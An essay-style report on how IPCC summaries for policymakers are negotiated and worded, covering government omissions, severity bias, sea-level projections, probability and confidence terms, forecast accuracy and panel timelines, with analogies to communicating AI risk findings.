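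At the 2023 meeting on the sixth assessment, Finland wanted the summary to call fossil fuels the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia resisted, and the line did not appear, according to the journalist Ajit Niranjan, whom EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* quotes. The approved opening still states that human activities have "unequivocally" caused global warming, but it attributes emissions to "unsustainable energy use", land use, lifestyles and patterns of consumption. This wording does not name coal, oil or gas, and is broad enough for an oil exporter to accept.

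Omissions like this can have practical consequences. *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* (Hai, 2025) reports that oil-producing countries also got references to the need to phase out fossil fuels removed during the approval of the sixth assessment. The part of the report on mitigation mentions a phase-out only once, in passing. When the United Arab Emirates hosted the UN climate talks, a spokesperson could defend its position as "quoting the science". A government could argue that "need" is a policy judgement that does not belong in a scientific summary, but that is a much less convincing reason to remove a sentence about what causes warming.

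Governments sometimes settle a dispute by moving contested details into a footnote. In 2023, five countries including India, China and Saudi Arabia wanted to remove a bracketed mention of carbon dioxide and methane from a sentence about greenhouse gases. A small informal group agreed to delete the brackets and give the exact contribution of each gas in a footnote, according to IISD. This made the summary more precise, but readers who skip the footnote get less information than before.

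### Evidence that summaries lean toward the severe end

*Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, a working paper published in May by Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), found that the summaries governments approve sound more severe on average than the technical text behind them. If governments mainly softened the text, the summaries should sound milder. The paper uses about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from all six IPCC assessments and ten American and British news outlets. Claims become more severe between the Technical Summary, a longer document for specialists, and the Summary for Policymakers, and again between that summary and the press. At both steps they stay inside the ranges that the IPCC accepts.

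Three language models each rated every pair from −2, if the second text stressed the milder part of the range in the first, to +2, if it stressed the more severe part, as Pielke explains in his commentary *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* If the technical text gives a possible sea level rise of 0.28 to 1.01 metres, a summary that repeats the whole range would score about zero, and one that mentions only the upper figure would score above zero. The models also checked whether the summary dropped calibrated terms such as "very likely" and whether it singled out the worst emissions scenarios. Most of the shift came from stressing larger magnitudes, less from dropping uncertainty terms, and almost none from picking scenarios.

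The shift is small. For the step into the Summary for Policymakers, it ranges from 4% to 13% of the largest possible upward score, which is +2, and was largest in the 2007 assessment. A 13% shift is an average of 0.26 points, the same as if 26 claims in 100 moved up one point and the rest did not move. A 4% shift is the same as if 8 claims in 100 did.

All three models' results were in the same direction, but models trained on much the same text may share a tendency to rate a short, confident sentence as more severe than a long, qualified one. Such a tendency would affect this comparison because summaries consist of short sentences. Pielke considers the result potentially very significant but calls it preliminary, because the data files were not yet public and nobody had replicated it.

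More importantly, the study's comparison with the Technical Summary can't isolate what governments change. IPCC authors first turn the Technical Summary into a draft Summary for Policymakers, which governments then revise. If the authors chose striking numbers and governments toned some of them down, the final text could still score higher than the Technical Summary. Scoring the drafts that went to governments, which are available, would separate the effects of the two steps.

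Matching also excludes deleted claims, because they have no counterpart in the final summary. If the meeting removes a paragraph on who emitted what and leaves a paragraph on heatwaves untouched, the average severity of the remaining pairs does not fall. The method can therefore detect a change in emphasis but misses almost all omissions, which is where authors have the least protection.

Even if a summary does lean toward severity, that isn't necessarily an error. Someone planning a sea wall has good reason to care more about the top of the projected range than the bottom, so a summary that emphasizes the top may serve them well. It becomes misleading if the reader mistakes the upper end for the expected result.

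Pielke's commentary draws stronger conclusions in the other direction. Pielke argues that the study understates the exaggeration, because the technical text already relies on emissions scenarios that Pielke regards as implausibly extreme, and also presents the result as refuting the view that climate scientists understate their findings. Neither conclusion follows from the comparison. Scenarios are chosen earlier, in research and in the chapters, and Galiani and colleagues did not test those stages. A summary can also be more severe than its technical source while both understate what later happens, so only comparison with later observations can settle whether climate scientists understate their findings.

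### Stronger on harm, weaker on responsibility

The results could still be consistent if approval affects different kinds of statements differently. Few governments are harmed when a summary stresses the upper end of a range for sea level rise or crop losses, and some benefit. But a statement about whose emissions caused the harm, or which fuel must be phased out, hurts particular governments that take part in the approval. If so, summaries would emphasise the size of the danger and include less about its causes and who should act.

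Bayer and Crippa (2025) found in *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations* that governments try hardest to shape the passages that affect their national interests. Governments tend to comment more if their countries depend on oil, consume a lot of beef or are vulnerable to climate change. Small island states, several of which comment heavily, have a strong interest in keeping the harms prominent. The rule that the summary must be consistent with the underlying report helps them, because authors can defend any number within the reported range, but it doesn't protect a passage that governments have agreed to drop.

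The 2014 mitigation summary is the clearest example. The figures removed from it grouped emissions by region and income, and another dispute was over how well the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting emissions, had worked. Both subjects affected the negotiations then under way toward the Paris Agreement. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group, denied that the document had become a summary by policymakers rather than for them, and said it was still firmly based on science (PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*). But he also regretted the lack of wider agreement on evaluating past policies. These positions are compatible, because a summary can omit something important even if every remaining sentence is accurate.

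Other cases fit less well. The carbon budget has obvious implications for responsibility, yet the text on it was kept and expanded. In 2023, India and several other countries wanted figures for emissions since 1850 beside those since 1990. The 1990 figures alone would have drawn attention away from the countries that industrialised first. The authors confirmed that both sets were accurate, and the meeting included both. So a sentence about responsibility can be included when the countries pressing for it are powerful enough and a balancing number is available. Findings about harm are sometimes removed too. The box on avoiding dangerous interference with the climate was dropped from the 2014 synthesis report, a few months after the impacts meeting had approved a similar box and made it a third longer.

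The explanation is therefore plausible but untested. If it is right, the shift toward severity should be largest for claims about physical changes and impacts, and small or negative for claims about emissions and policy. A fairly simple test would be to score the three working groups separately and count the claims that appear in the government draft but not in the approved text.

Bayer and Crippa list AI among the subjects on which international bodies depend on governments for expertise and may find it hard to stay independent of them. If the pattern in climate summaries carried over to AI, a summary that governments had to approve might describe a dangerous capability plainly but omit which country's companies had built the model. That omission could spare a government embarrassment without softening the finding, but readers would find it harder to work out who should act on it.

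## Whether climate assessments understated the danger

Later observations can show whether climate scientists understate the danger, but comparing IPCC texts with one another cannot. So far the observations suggest that the IPCC has projected global warming fairly well but was slow to anticipate the loss of polar ice. It is much harder to establish whether joint drafting contributed to the errors about ice.

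### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that climate scientists tend to understate the danger, although critics often accuse them of alarmism. They think scientists ask for more evidence before accepting an alarming conclusion than a mild one, and call this bias "erring on the side of least drama". This is a stronger claim than saying that scientists are cautious, because someone who only wanted to stay close to colleagues' estimates would err too high about as often as too low.

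Brysse and colleagues trace the habit of understatement mainly to scientific culture. Scientists prize restraint and detachment, and a dramatic claim can lose them the respect of their peers. Conventional statistical tests also limit false positives more strictly than missed effects. Political attacks encourage understatement too, but Brysse and colleagues doubt that these explain everything, because they see similar behaviour in disputes with no political stakes. They cite the argument in the 1980s and 1990s over whether a meteorite killed the dinosaurs, an idea some geologists resisted partly because their profession preferred gradual explanations. This example shows that scientists can resist a good idea because it is dramatic, but it doesn't show how often they do, and geologists have presumably also rejected many dramatic ideas that were wrong.

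A false alarm can strengthen scientists' habit of understating danger. In January 1992, NASA scientists found high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic, and in February they warned that an ozone hole could open there that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman promised no further press release "until we have a complete story to tell". An Arctic hole comparable to some Antarctic ones did form in 2011. The chemistry behind the 1992 warning was sound, and "could" was fair because the outcome depended on the weather, but the critics judged the warning by what happened that year. Waiting for a complete story avoids such criticism but delays the warning.

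Two of the scientists Brysse interviewed described something close to softening in the strict sense. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that for many IPCC scenarios, scientists' best guesses "were actually worse than those in the report". Neil Harris, a contributing author to two IPCC reports, thought each report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. Their testimony matters because it concerns what scientists privately believed, but the article includes no private estimates to compare with the published ones.

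Most of the evidence in the article comes instead from comparing projections with outcomes. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year on average, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than in any model the IPCC assessed for its 2007 report. The IPCC's projections also left out greenhouse gases from thawing permafrost, which holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. Brysse and colleagues admit some errors in the other direction. The first IPCC report, from 1990, projected more warming than occurred, and its median projection for sea level rise was also too high. The 2007 report was somewhat more forceful about hurricanes than a later group of ten experts.

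### How fast ice loss fell outside the range

If the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrated, it could raise the sea by 3 to 6 metres over centuries to millennia. In 2001 the IPCC considered this very unlikely to begin within the century, and published a rough upper bound for the longer term. New observations then showed parts of the ice sheet changing much faster than models had predicted. In early 2002 a large section of Larsen B, a floating ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up within five weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) pointed out that ice-sheet models captured neither the collapse nor the way the shelf had held the glaciers back. Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* quotes the passage.

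The 2007 report therefore had to account for a process that scientists could observe but not model. According to Brysse and colleagues, it could have used the old models and warned readers about the flaws, published a spread of rough estimates from simpler methods, or labelled its range a probable lower bound. Instead it included what could be calculated and assumed that ice flow would continue at the rate observed between 1993 and 2003.

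Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist in the German delegation to the approval meeting, broke down the resulting numbers on the blog RealClimate (2007). In the warmest scenario, the best estimates were 28 cm from the expansion of warming seawater, 12 cm from mountain glaciers and smaller ice caps, minus 3 cm from snowfall and melting on the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets, and plus 3 cm from the sheets' faster flow. These add up to 40 cm, with no net contribution from the two ice sheets.

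The draft that went to the approval meeting already left fast ice loss out of the range, so government approval did not remove it. The table compares Alley, Berntsen and colleagues, *Draft Summary for Policymakers* (October 2006), with the text that the IPCC approved in Paris in February 2007.

| | Draft, October 2006 | Approved text, February 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Range across all scenarios | 19 to 58 cm | 18 to 59 cm |
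| Central estimates | One for each scenario, from 28 to 43 cm | None |
| Comparison with the 2001 report | Projections are smaller | Midpoints are within 10%, and ranges would be similar if treated alike |
| Extra rise if ice flow speeds up with warming | 10 to 25% of the central estimate, or 4 to 11 cm in the warmest scenario | 10 to 20 cm at the top of the range |
| Anything beyond that | Not mentioned | Larger values "cannot be excluded", and no upper bound is possible |

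Most of these changes strengthened the warning. The allowance for faster ice flow roughly doubled, and the suggestion that the outlook had improved since 2001 disappeared. However, dropping the central estimates made the text less informative. The comparison does not show who asked for each change, and governments had already commented on an earlier draft. Outside critics may also have influenced the changes. Shortly before the meeting, AP's *Climate Report Called Too Rosy Before it's Released* quoted the polar ice specialist Lonnie Thompson complaining that the drafts' numbers ignored "the gorillas", Greenland and Antarctica.

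The German delegation also proposed removing the constant-flow assumption from the table, which would have lowered the numbers slightly but made it obvious that the figures excluded changes in ice flow. According to Rahmstorf, nobody supported this, and the authors objected partly because they could not recalculate the range quickly. The delegation also failed to get the summary to mention that models had reproduced a rise of only 1.2 mm a year between 1961 and 2003, when the sea had risen by 1.8 mm a year. This is one participant's account of arguments he lost, but it describes a government that pressed for a clearer statement of the danger and authors who resisted.

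### What readers took 59 centimetres to mean

The heading of the approved table stated that the range excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow", but many readers still treated 59 cm as the worst case. Some news articles reported that the IPCC had cut its upper limit from 88 cm in 2001 to 59 cm, although only the older figure included an allowance for uncertain ice flow in Greenland. In an interview for IEEE Spectrum's *Climate scientist questions consensus process*, Oppenheimer gave the example of Bjørn Lomborg, who was citing the range while arguing that sea level rise was no big deal.

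Oppenheimer and colleagues complained in 2007 that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus fixed expected outcomes in policymakers' minds and played down extreme ones. Solomon, Alley and colleagues, five scientists who had worked on the IPCC's summary, called the complaint misleading in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) and pointed to the summary's written qualifications. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues answered in *Response* (2008) that numbers grab attention, "whereas qualifications are often ignored".

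The IPCC had a reasonable defence, since its report contained nothing false and the qualifications were easy to find. But the figure that most people would remember had become smaller since 2001, even though the best evidence had become more worrying. Like OpenAI's statement about its Astra model, the phrase "cannot be excluded" gives no probability. A system card could mislead people in much the same way if a table showed a low score on a dangerous task and the caveat that the testers had probably not got the model's best performance appeared several pages later.

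Rahmstorf estimated that ice flow could add 20 cm or more to the 59 cm. Correcting a mismatch in the table might add about 15 cm more, because its sea level figures covered less warming than the temperature figures beside them. He concluded that a rise of more than a metre was possible. In March 2010, RealClimate (2010) listed four broad assessments and six papers that allowed for more than a metre by 2100, though Rahmstorf had written or co-written two of the papers.

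No one yet knows whether the 2007 range was too low. Wilson (2026), in *A simple climate change model for the concerned public*, cites measurements showing that sea level rise accelerated from 2.1 mm a year in 1993–2002 to 4.8 mm a year in 2014–2023. If the rate stayed at 4.8 mm, the sea in the mid-2090s would be roughly 45 cm above its level of around 1990, which is in the upper half of the 2007 range. Further acceleration could take it above the range.

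### Temperature, glaciers and the case against a general bias

The IPCC did not underestimate warming, its most important projection, as it should have done if scientists consistently avoided drama. Its 2007 summary compared its projections since 1990, of about 0.15°C to 0.3°C per decade, with observed warming of about 0.2°C per decade between 1990 and 2005. Wilson finds the same average rate, 0.20°C per decade, for the 50 years to 2023. The rate for 2005–2024 was higher, at 0.27°C, but Wilson thinks the period is too short to infer a lasting acceleration.

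The fact-checking site Science Feedback asked several scientists to review a 2019 newspaper essay on how scientists "got climate change so wrong", and they disputed its claim that climate change had been underestimated. In the resulting review, *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, Alexis Berg of Harvard comments that the planet has warmed about as fast as projected. Berg agrees that polar ice has melted faster than early projections suggested, but attributes this to how little anyone then knew about ice sheets. Amber Kerr of the University of California, Davis, objects that the essay selected underestimates and ignored projections that were accurate or too high. The reviewers also show that the IPCC considered West Antarctica in its 1990 report, which called the ice sheet a "special concern" but judged a major outflow unlikely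 within the next century.

Brysse and colleagues also have a selection problem. They concede that they could draw on only a small share of all climate projections, and two of their main sources use much of the same data. Their sea level comparisons cover about 15 years, and according to the 2006 draft summary, it was unknown whether the faster rise since 1993 was a lasting trend or a temporary fluctuation. They also rely on a 2008 comparison by Roger Pielke Jr., which RealClimate (2008) criticised for plotting each sea level projection as a single line without its large range of uncertainty. Rahmstorf acknowledged that the gap between models and observations might not be significant. The evidence available in 2013 therefore suggested but did not establish that the IPCC had underestimated sea level rise, and the evidence of a bias across climate science as a whole was weak.

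Overstatements can also survive review, even with many authors and reviewers. The same 2007 assessment wrongly predicted that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035, a far more dramatic claim than anything in the sea level table. One such error does not disprove a general tendency toward caution.

### Whether drafting was to blame

Even where the IPCC did underestimate a change, the drafting process may have contributed little to the error. The science of the day may have been wrong, or individual scientists may have been too reticent before they joined any panel. Changing how a group writes and approves its text would help only if the text understated what the group's members believed.

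The underestimate of Arctic sea ice loss looks like a failure of the science. Every model the IPCC assessed projected the loss too slowly, so a single author using the same models would probably have made the same mistake. The early ozone assessments are a less clear case. Until scientists reported the Antarctic hole in 1985, nearly all models left out the chemical reactions that turned out to explain it. But Oppenheimer and colleagues add that some scientists were already concerned about such reactions, and that the assessments generally played down this uncertainty. The assessments would have been more useful if they had reported this minority concern, even though nobody could yet have quantified it.

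Hansen (2007) emphasises individual scientists' reticence as the explanation. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called this warning alarmist as more authoritative, and he believed that such scientists also won research money more easily. If so, the pressure affects what scientists study and publish long before a panel meets, and even a secret ballot of the panel's members could produce answers that are too mild. The reaction to NASA's ozone warning is also an example of pressure outside panels, since it followed one agency's press release rather than a negotiated report.

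The West Antarctic case comes closest to isolating the effect of writing as a group. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, interviewed the people involved and concluded that the 2007 authors gave no projection partly because of new information and partly because of how the IPCC had chosen people and organised them into writing groups. The best evidence for the second reason is a comparison within the IPCC, found in extracts reproduced in Curry's *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012). Authors dealing with the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which was also disputed, published the full range of plausible values. A separate working group, on the impacts of climate change, gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea-level rise and stated its confidence in it. A lack of consensus therefore did not force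 the authors to leave the number out.

It is less clear that the group suppressed its members' views. The interviewees never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, and several authors told Brysse and colleagues that the decision was the best judgement possible at the time. Individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres soon afterwards, but they could draw on newer research. The IPCC's rules on evidence are another possible cause. The rough methods that might have supplied a number had not yet been peer reviewed, so a lone author under the same rules might have left them out too. If those rules were the main obstacle, accepting newer evidence would have helped more than changing who had to agree.

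None of these cases fully isolates the effect of joint drafting. In the ice-sheet case, a group chose a presentation that left readers with too narrow a picture of the risk, but this doesn't show that the members' own estimates were higher. Testing whether they were would require estimates that the same specialists had given separately, from the same evidence, before they began to write. Oppenheimer and colleagues noted in 2007 that ways of collecting expert judgements already existed, and thought the results would have been particularly useful for West Antarctica.

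## Probability words, confidence scales and numbers

When the IPCC warned in 2007 that larger rises in sea level "cannot be excluded", it already had a standard vocabulary for probabilities. Those terms are more informative than "may", but readers often misunderstand them, and many of the IPCC's labels do not express a probability.

### Likelihood and confidence

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines two scales that IPCC authors use. The likelihood scale assigns words to probabilities. "Virtually certain" means at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "about as likely as not" 33% to 66%. "Unlikely" means at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. The categories overlap, so an author who thinks an event is 95% probable can truthfully call it "likely".

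The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and describes how well founded a claim is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings without a fixed formula. Confidence is different from probability. Anyone can say with very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. For a bent coin that nobody has tossed, 50% may still be the best estimate, but confidence in it should be low.

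The choice of term depends on how much a team knows. If it hardly understands a process, it should describe only the evidence and agreement. If it knows the direction or rough size of a change, it should add a confidence level where it can. If it can estimate a probability, it should give a likelihood or, preferably, the full range of probabilities. A likelihood should normally rest on high confidence, but authors sometimes give one without it. The 2013 report, for example, said with only medium confidence that a doubling of carbon dioxide was "very unlikely" to eventually warm the planet by more than 6°C.

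In the invented bioweapons trial, the test team's 70% would count as "likely". But nobody had tested laboratory work, so the team might have only medium confidence in that estimate. On a strict reading of the rules, the team would then leave out the 70% and publish "medium confidence that the model would help a novice toward a weapon".

Readers can also mistake a confidence rating for a probability. "Low confidence" in a danger means the evidence is weak or disputed, but it is easy to read as "this probably won't happen". For a new technology with few studies, that mistake would make many warnings seem weaker. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to reserve low-confidence findings for areas of major concern, so other low-confidence findings may never be reported.

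Even IPCC authors mix the confidence and likelihood scales. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed experts working on the sixth assessment. They gave wider probability ranges for likelihood terms labelled "medium confidence" than for the same terms labelled "high confidence", although the official ranges do not change with confidence. Among physical scientists, 81% reported following the guidance always or very frequently, compared with about half of the social scientists and engineers.

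American intelligence agencies have had similar trouble. In a joint assessment published in January 2017, the CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, point out that the document explained fourteen probability terms but used none of them in its key judgements. Readers could tell that the agencies disagreed, but not whether the National Security Agency thought the claim less probable or only had weaker grounds for it.

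Another drawback of confidence labels is that no outcome can prove them wrong. If only three of ten "likely" claims turn out to be true, the authors were probably overconfident, but if the claims were labeled "medium confidence", the authors can reply that they were describing the evidence. Such a label comes close to blurring a finding, although it helps readers judge whether more research could change the answer. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* says that "high confidence" after a general statement seems to add little more than "we think that". *Confident, likely, or both*, an article on three IPCC special reports, finds that authors have nonetheless come to use confidence terms more often.

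Likelihood terms may also be harder to check than they look. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, argues that they express only how compatible the evidence is with a claim, because IPCC authors calculate them using statistical methods that define probability in different ways.

### What readers take the words to mean

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave a planned invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. In their report to President Kennedy, they wrote that it had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the report expected readers to understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable (Friedman et al.).

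Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested the IPCC's probability terms on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. Each volunteer read 13 sentences from the 2007 report, a few slightly altered, and estimated the probability the authors meant. Some saw only the words, some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range printed beside each term. The table below gives their median estimates.

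| Term | IPCC definition | Words in the text | Words and numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers pulled the probabilities toward 50%, which makes a probable danger seem less likely and an improbable one more likely. Readers of a system card that called serious misuse "very unlikely" might therefore worry more than its authors intended. The result for "very unlikely" may be exaggerated, though, because one of the three sentences containing the phrase had a confusing double negative.

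Access to the table of definitions helped only a little. Volunteers gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought a term could mean. This range fell entirely within the official one 6% of the time without the table and 14% with it. Printing numbers in the sentence helped more, cutting the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. Readers also gave narrower ranges when the printed range was narrower. For "very likely", their ranges were typically 11 points wide when the printed range was 5 points wide, compared with 23 points when they saw the standard range.

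A much larger study, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, found the same pull toward 50% in all 25 of its samples, Budescu told an IPCC meeting (*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, 2016). Only 27% of people understood the terms as the IPCC did, and 40% did when they saw the numbers, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. Printing numbers is therefore an easy improvement, but most readers still got the meaning wrong.

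Budescu also recommends redefining the words to match everyday use. In a reanalysis, definitions based on American usage matched about 40% of Australian and British responses, compared with 26% for the IPCC's definitions. Redefining the words would reduce misunderstanding partly because each term would stand for a weaker claim. An author who believes something is 95% probable would still do better to write 95%.

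Clear wording also fails if readers don't take it in. The IPCC's sixth assessment reported that global emissions had to peak by 2025 to keep warming to 1.5°C, and news outlets covered this widely. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas* (Kenny and Geese, 2025) describes a late 2023 survey that asked 100 British members of parliament to pick the year from six options. Just under 15% chose correctly, slightly fewer than expected from random guessing.

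### Counting cautious words

In *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (2019), Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues counted 1,979 confidence terms and 1,212 likelihood terms in the IPCC's 2013 report on physical science. In the Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were "medium" or lower, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely", which mean odds of only about two to one. The researchers call this tone "remarkably conservative", given how strongly scientists agree that humans are changing the climate.

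The count alone cannot show that the authors were too cautious, and Herrando-Pérez and colleagues give several of the reasons. IPCC authors are allowed to state findings as plain facts when the evidence is overwhelming, so the most certain conclusions often have no label and aren't counted. Rating the parts of a single firm conclusion can also add many cautious labels to the count. The 2013 summary stated as a fact that the combined influences on the Earth's energy balance were warming the planet. It then rated ten of those influences separately, six of them with low or medium confidence.

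Authors can also choose how wide a range to report. Suppose a team's best estimate of sea level rise is 50 cm, with a standard deviation of 10 cm and a bell-shaped distribution. The team could write that the rise is "likely" to be between 40 and 60 cm, or "very likely" to be between 34 and 66 cm. Both sentences express the same belief, but the first counts as more cautious.

A summary may use "medium confidence" often because that is the right level of confidence for its field. Only the authors' private estimates or later outcomes could show that it was too cautious. A strong label doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the mistaken prediction about Himalayan glaciers was labelled "very likely".

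### Whether precision costs accuracy

Drafters have a good reason to prefer words to numbers, since a number can suggest more knowledge than they have. People also tend to be overconfident, so vague categories might make their estimates less extreme and therefore more accurate.

The Brier score can test this. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens (0.3 squared) and 0.49 if it doesn't (0.7 squared). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

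Suppose a company thinks each of ten statements about its models is 90% likely to be true. It could publish that figure, or it could use a vaguer category, which readers interpret as the midpoint of the category's range. The table gives the average score for two possible outcomes.

| What the company publishes | Nine of ten are true | Seven of ten are true |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| The highest of three categories (83%) | 0.094 | 0.228 |
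| The higher of two categories (75%) | 0.113 | 0.213 |
| "May" (50%) | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If nine statements are true, the company was well calibrated, and each step toward vagueness makes its estimates less accurate. If only seven are true, it was overconfident, and rounding to two or three categories reduces the error. Whether vagueness helps or hurts accuracy therefore depends on how good people's estimates are.

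Between 2011 and 2015 an American intelligence research agency ran forecasting tournaments with questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts from these tournaments, made by 1,832 volunteers on 380 questions. They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a category and calculated how much the Brier score worsened. The table shows the increase in error for the median question.

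| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| All | 0.9% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Superforecasters (top 2%) | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

The seven categories are those that American intelligence analysts now use for probability. The three-category scale corresponds to low, medium and high confidence, and the two-category scale to phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that a claim is probably true. The superforecasters' losses look very large partly because their errors were small to begin with.

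Precision therefore did not reduce accuracy overall, but most of the benefit came from having several clearly defined categories. Going from seven categories to exact percentages reduced the typical error only slightly. These figures also hold only if readers know where each category begins and ends. Budescu's experiments show that they often don't, so words probably lose more information in practice than the figures suggest.

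The one exception was for ordinary forecasters' probabilities close to 0 or 100%. Rounding these to about 7% or 93% slightly improved the median score, although it worsened the average. A drafting team should therefore probably hesitate before writing "99% safe".

Education and numeracy did not predict which forecasters could usefully make fine distinctions, but working in a team and an hour of training both helped. The tournament differed from the drafting of AI findings, however. Its forecasts looked only 76 days ahead on average, and every question had a clear answer. Forecasters also had no product to sell and no colleagues who had to approve their number. Friedman and colleagues expect people to judge present facts, such as what a model can already do, at least as precisely as future events, but they had no data to test this.

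### Rewriting a "could"

In a set of slides, *How much better can we get*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock reports that people take "it could happen" to mean anything from a 2% to a 56% chance, and "a real possibility" to mean anything from 22% to 89%.

In 2013 the IPCC wrote that the collapse of marine-based parts of the Antarctic ice sheet "could" raise the sea substantially above the likely range during this century. It added, with medium confidence, that the extra rise would not exceed several tenths of a metre. Readers learned roughly how much a collapse might raise the sea, but not how probable a collapse was. A clearer version, with invented figures, would be: "We think there is a 5% chance that, by 2100, this collapse will have raised the sea at least 20 cm above the likely range." A coastal planner could use that estimate, and a specialist who thought the chance was 15% would know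 which figure to dispute.

A number helps less if the event is vague. Budescu, Broomell and Por note that people may disagree about what counts as a "large abrupt transition" even if they agree on its probability. OpenAI's biological threshold refers to "meaningful" help, so a claim that such help is 70% likely would still be vague.

The invented company's blurred sentence was "The model may offer some help to some users under certain conditions." It could instead write, "We think it 70% likely that a laboratory trial with at least 300 novices, completed by the end of 2027, will find that those using the model finish more stages than those without it." This claim is narrower because finishing laboratory stages is not the same as building a weapon, but people can check it without waiting for an attack. After a few dozen such statements, outsiders could calculate the company's Brier score.

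## How long expert panels take to issue a warning

A precise warning can still arrive after the decision it was meant to inform. Expert panels have taken from a few days to several years to answer a question, and another step often takes longer than the drafting.

An expert panel's work has six stages: commissioning, evidence cut-off, drafting, review, approval and publication. During commissioning, somebody decides to ask for a report, settles the question, finds the money and picks the members. After the evidence cut-off, the panel no longer considers new studies. Drafting and review usually alternate. Delay begins only once the evidence is sufficient for a judgement, so a long process does not necessarily involve delay. The evidence can become sufficient halfway through drafting, or years before anyone commissions a panel.

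### Five years for an IPCC report

The IPCC is working on its seventh assessment. The table shows the stages of that assessment's first main report, on physical science. It combines the IPCC's (2025) proposed timetable with the dates of the steps already taken.

| Stage | Dates |
|---|---|
| Commissioning | July 2023 (assessment cycle begins) to August 2025 (authors selected) |
| Drafting | Four meetings of authors, December 2025 to July 2027 |
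| Review by experts | August to October 2026 |
| Review by experts and governments | May to June 2027 |
| Final review by governments | December 2027 to February 2028 |
| Approval | 1 to 5 May 2028 |

Under this plan the report takes 58 months, and half of that time passes before the authors first meet. Governments spent part of that half planning other reports, and they did not agree on an outline for this one until early 2025. The three reviews take about 25 weeks in total. Each closes on a fixed date, so a slow reviewer cannot hold up the others. The line-by-line approval, which attracts most of the criticism, is supposed to take five days.

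The evidence cut-off adds a further lag. The IPCC sets one so that authors have time to evaluate everything they include. For the previous report on physical science, journals had to accept a paper by 31 January 2021 for it to be included, and governments approved the report that August, so it was missing at least six months of research when it appeared. This matters little for a subject like the long-term warming trend, but would matter much more for AI, where developers can release several new models in six months.

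### The dispute over the timetable

Governments have never approved the later dates in the table. They have argued about the timetable since January 2024, and the sessions in February 2025, October 2025 and March 2026 all ended without agreement. The work plan the IPCC (2025) prepared for the October 2025 session marked every stage of the physical science report from 2027 onward as "TBD".

The main question is whether all three reports, on physical science, impacts and mitigation, should appear in time for the second "global stocktake", which ends at the COP33 climate summit in late 2028. The stocktake is a review, held every five years, of progress under the Paris Agreement, and it informs countries' next climate targets.

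Governments reduced seven proposals to four at the session in Addis Ababa in October 2026. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (2026), an account of the meeting by Prerna Bomzan of the advocacy group Third World Network, lists the four.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
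| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

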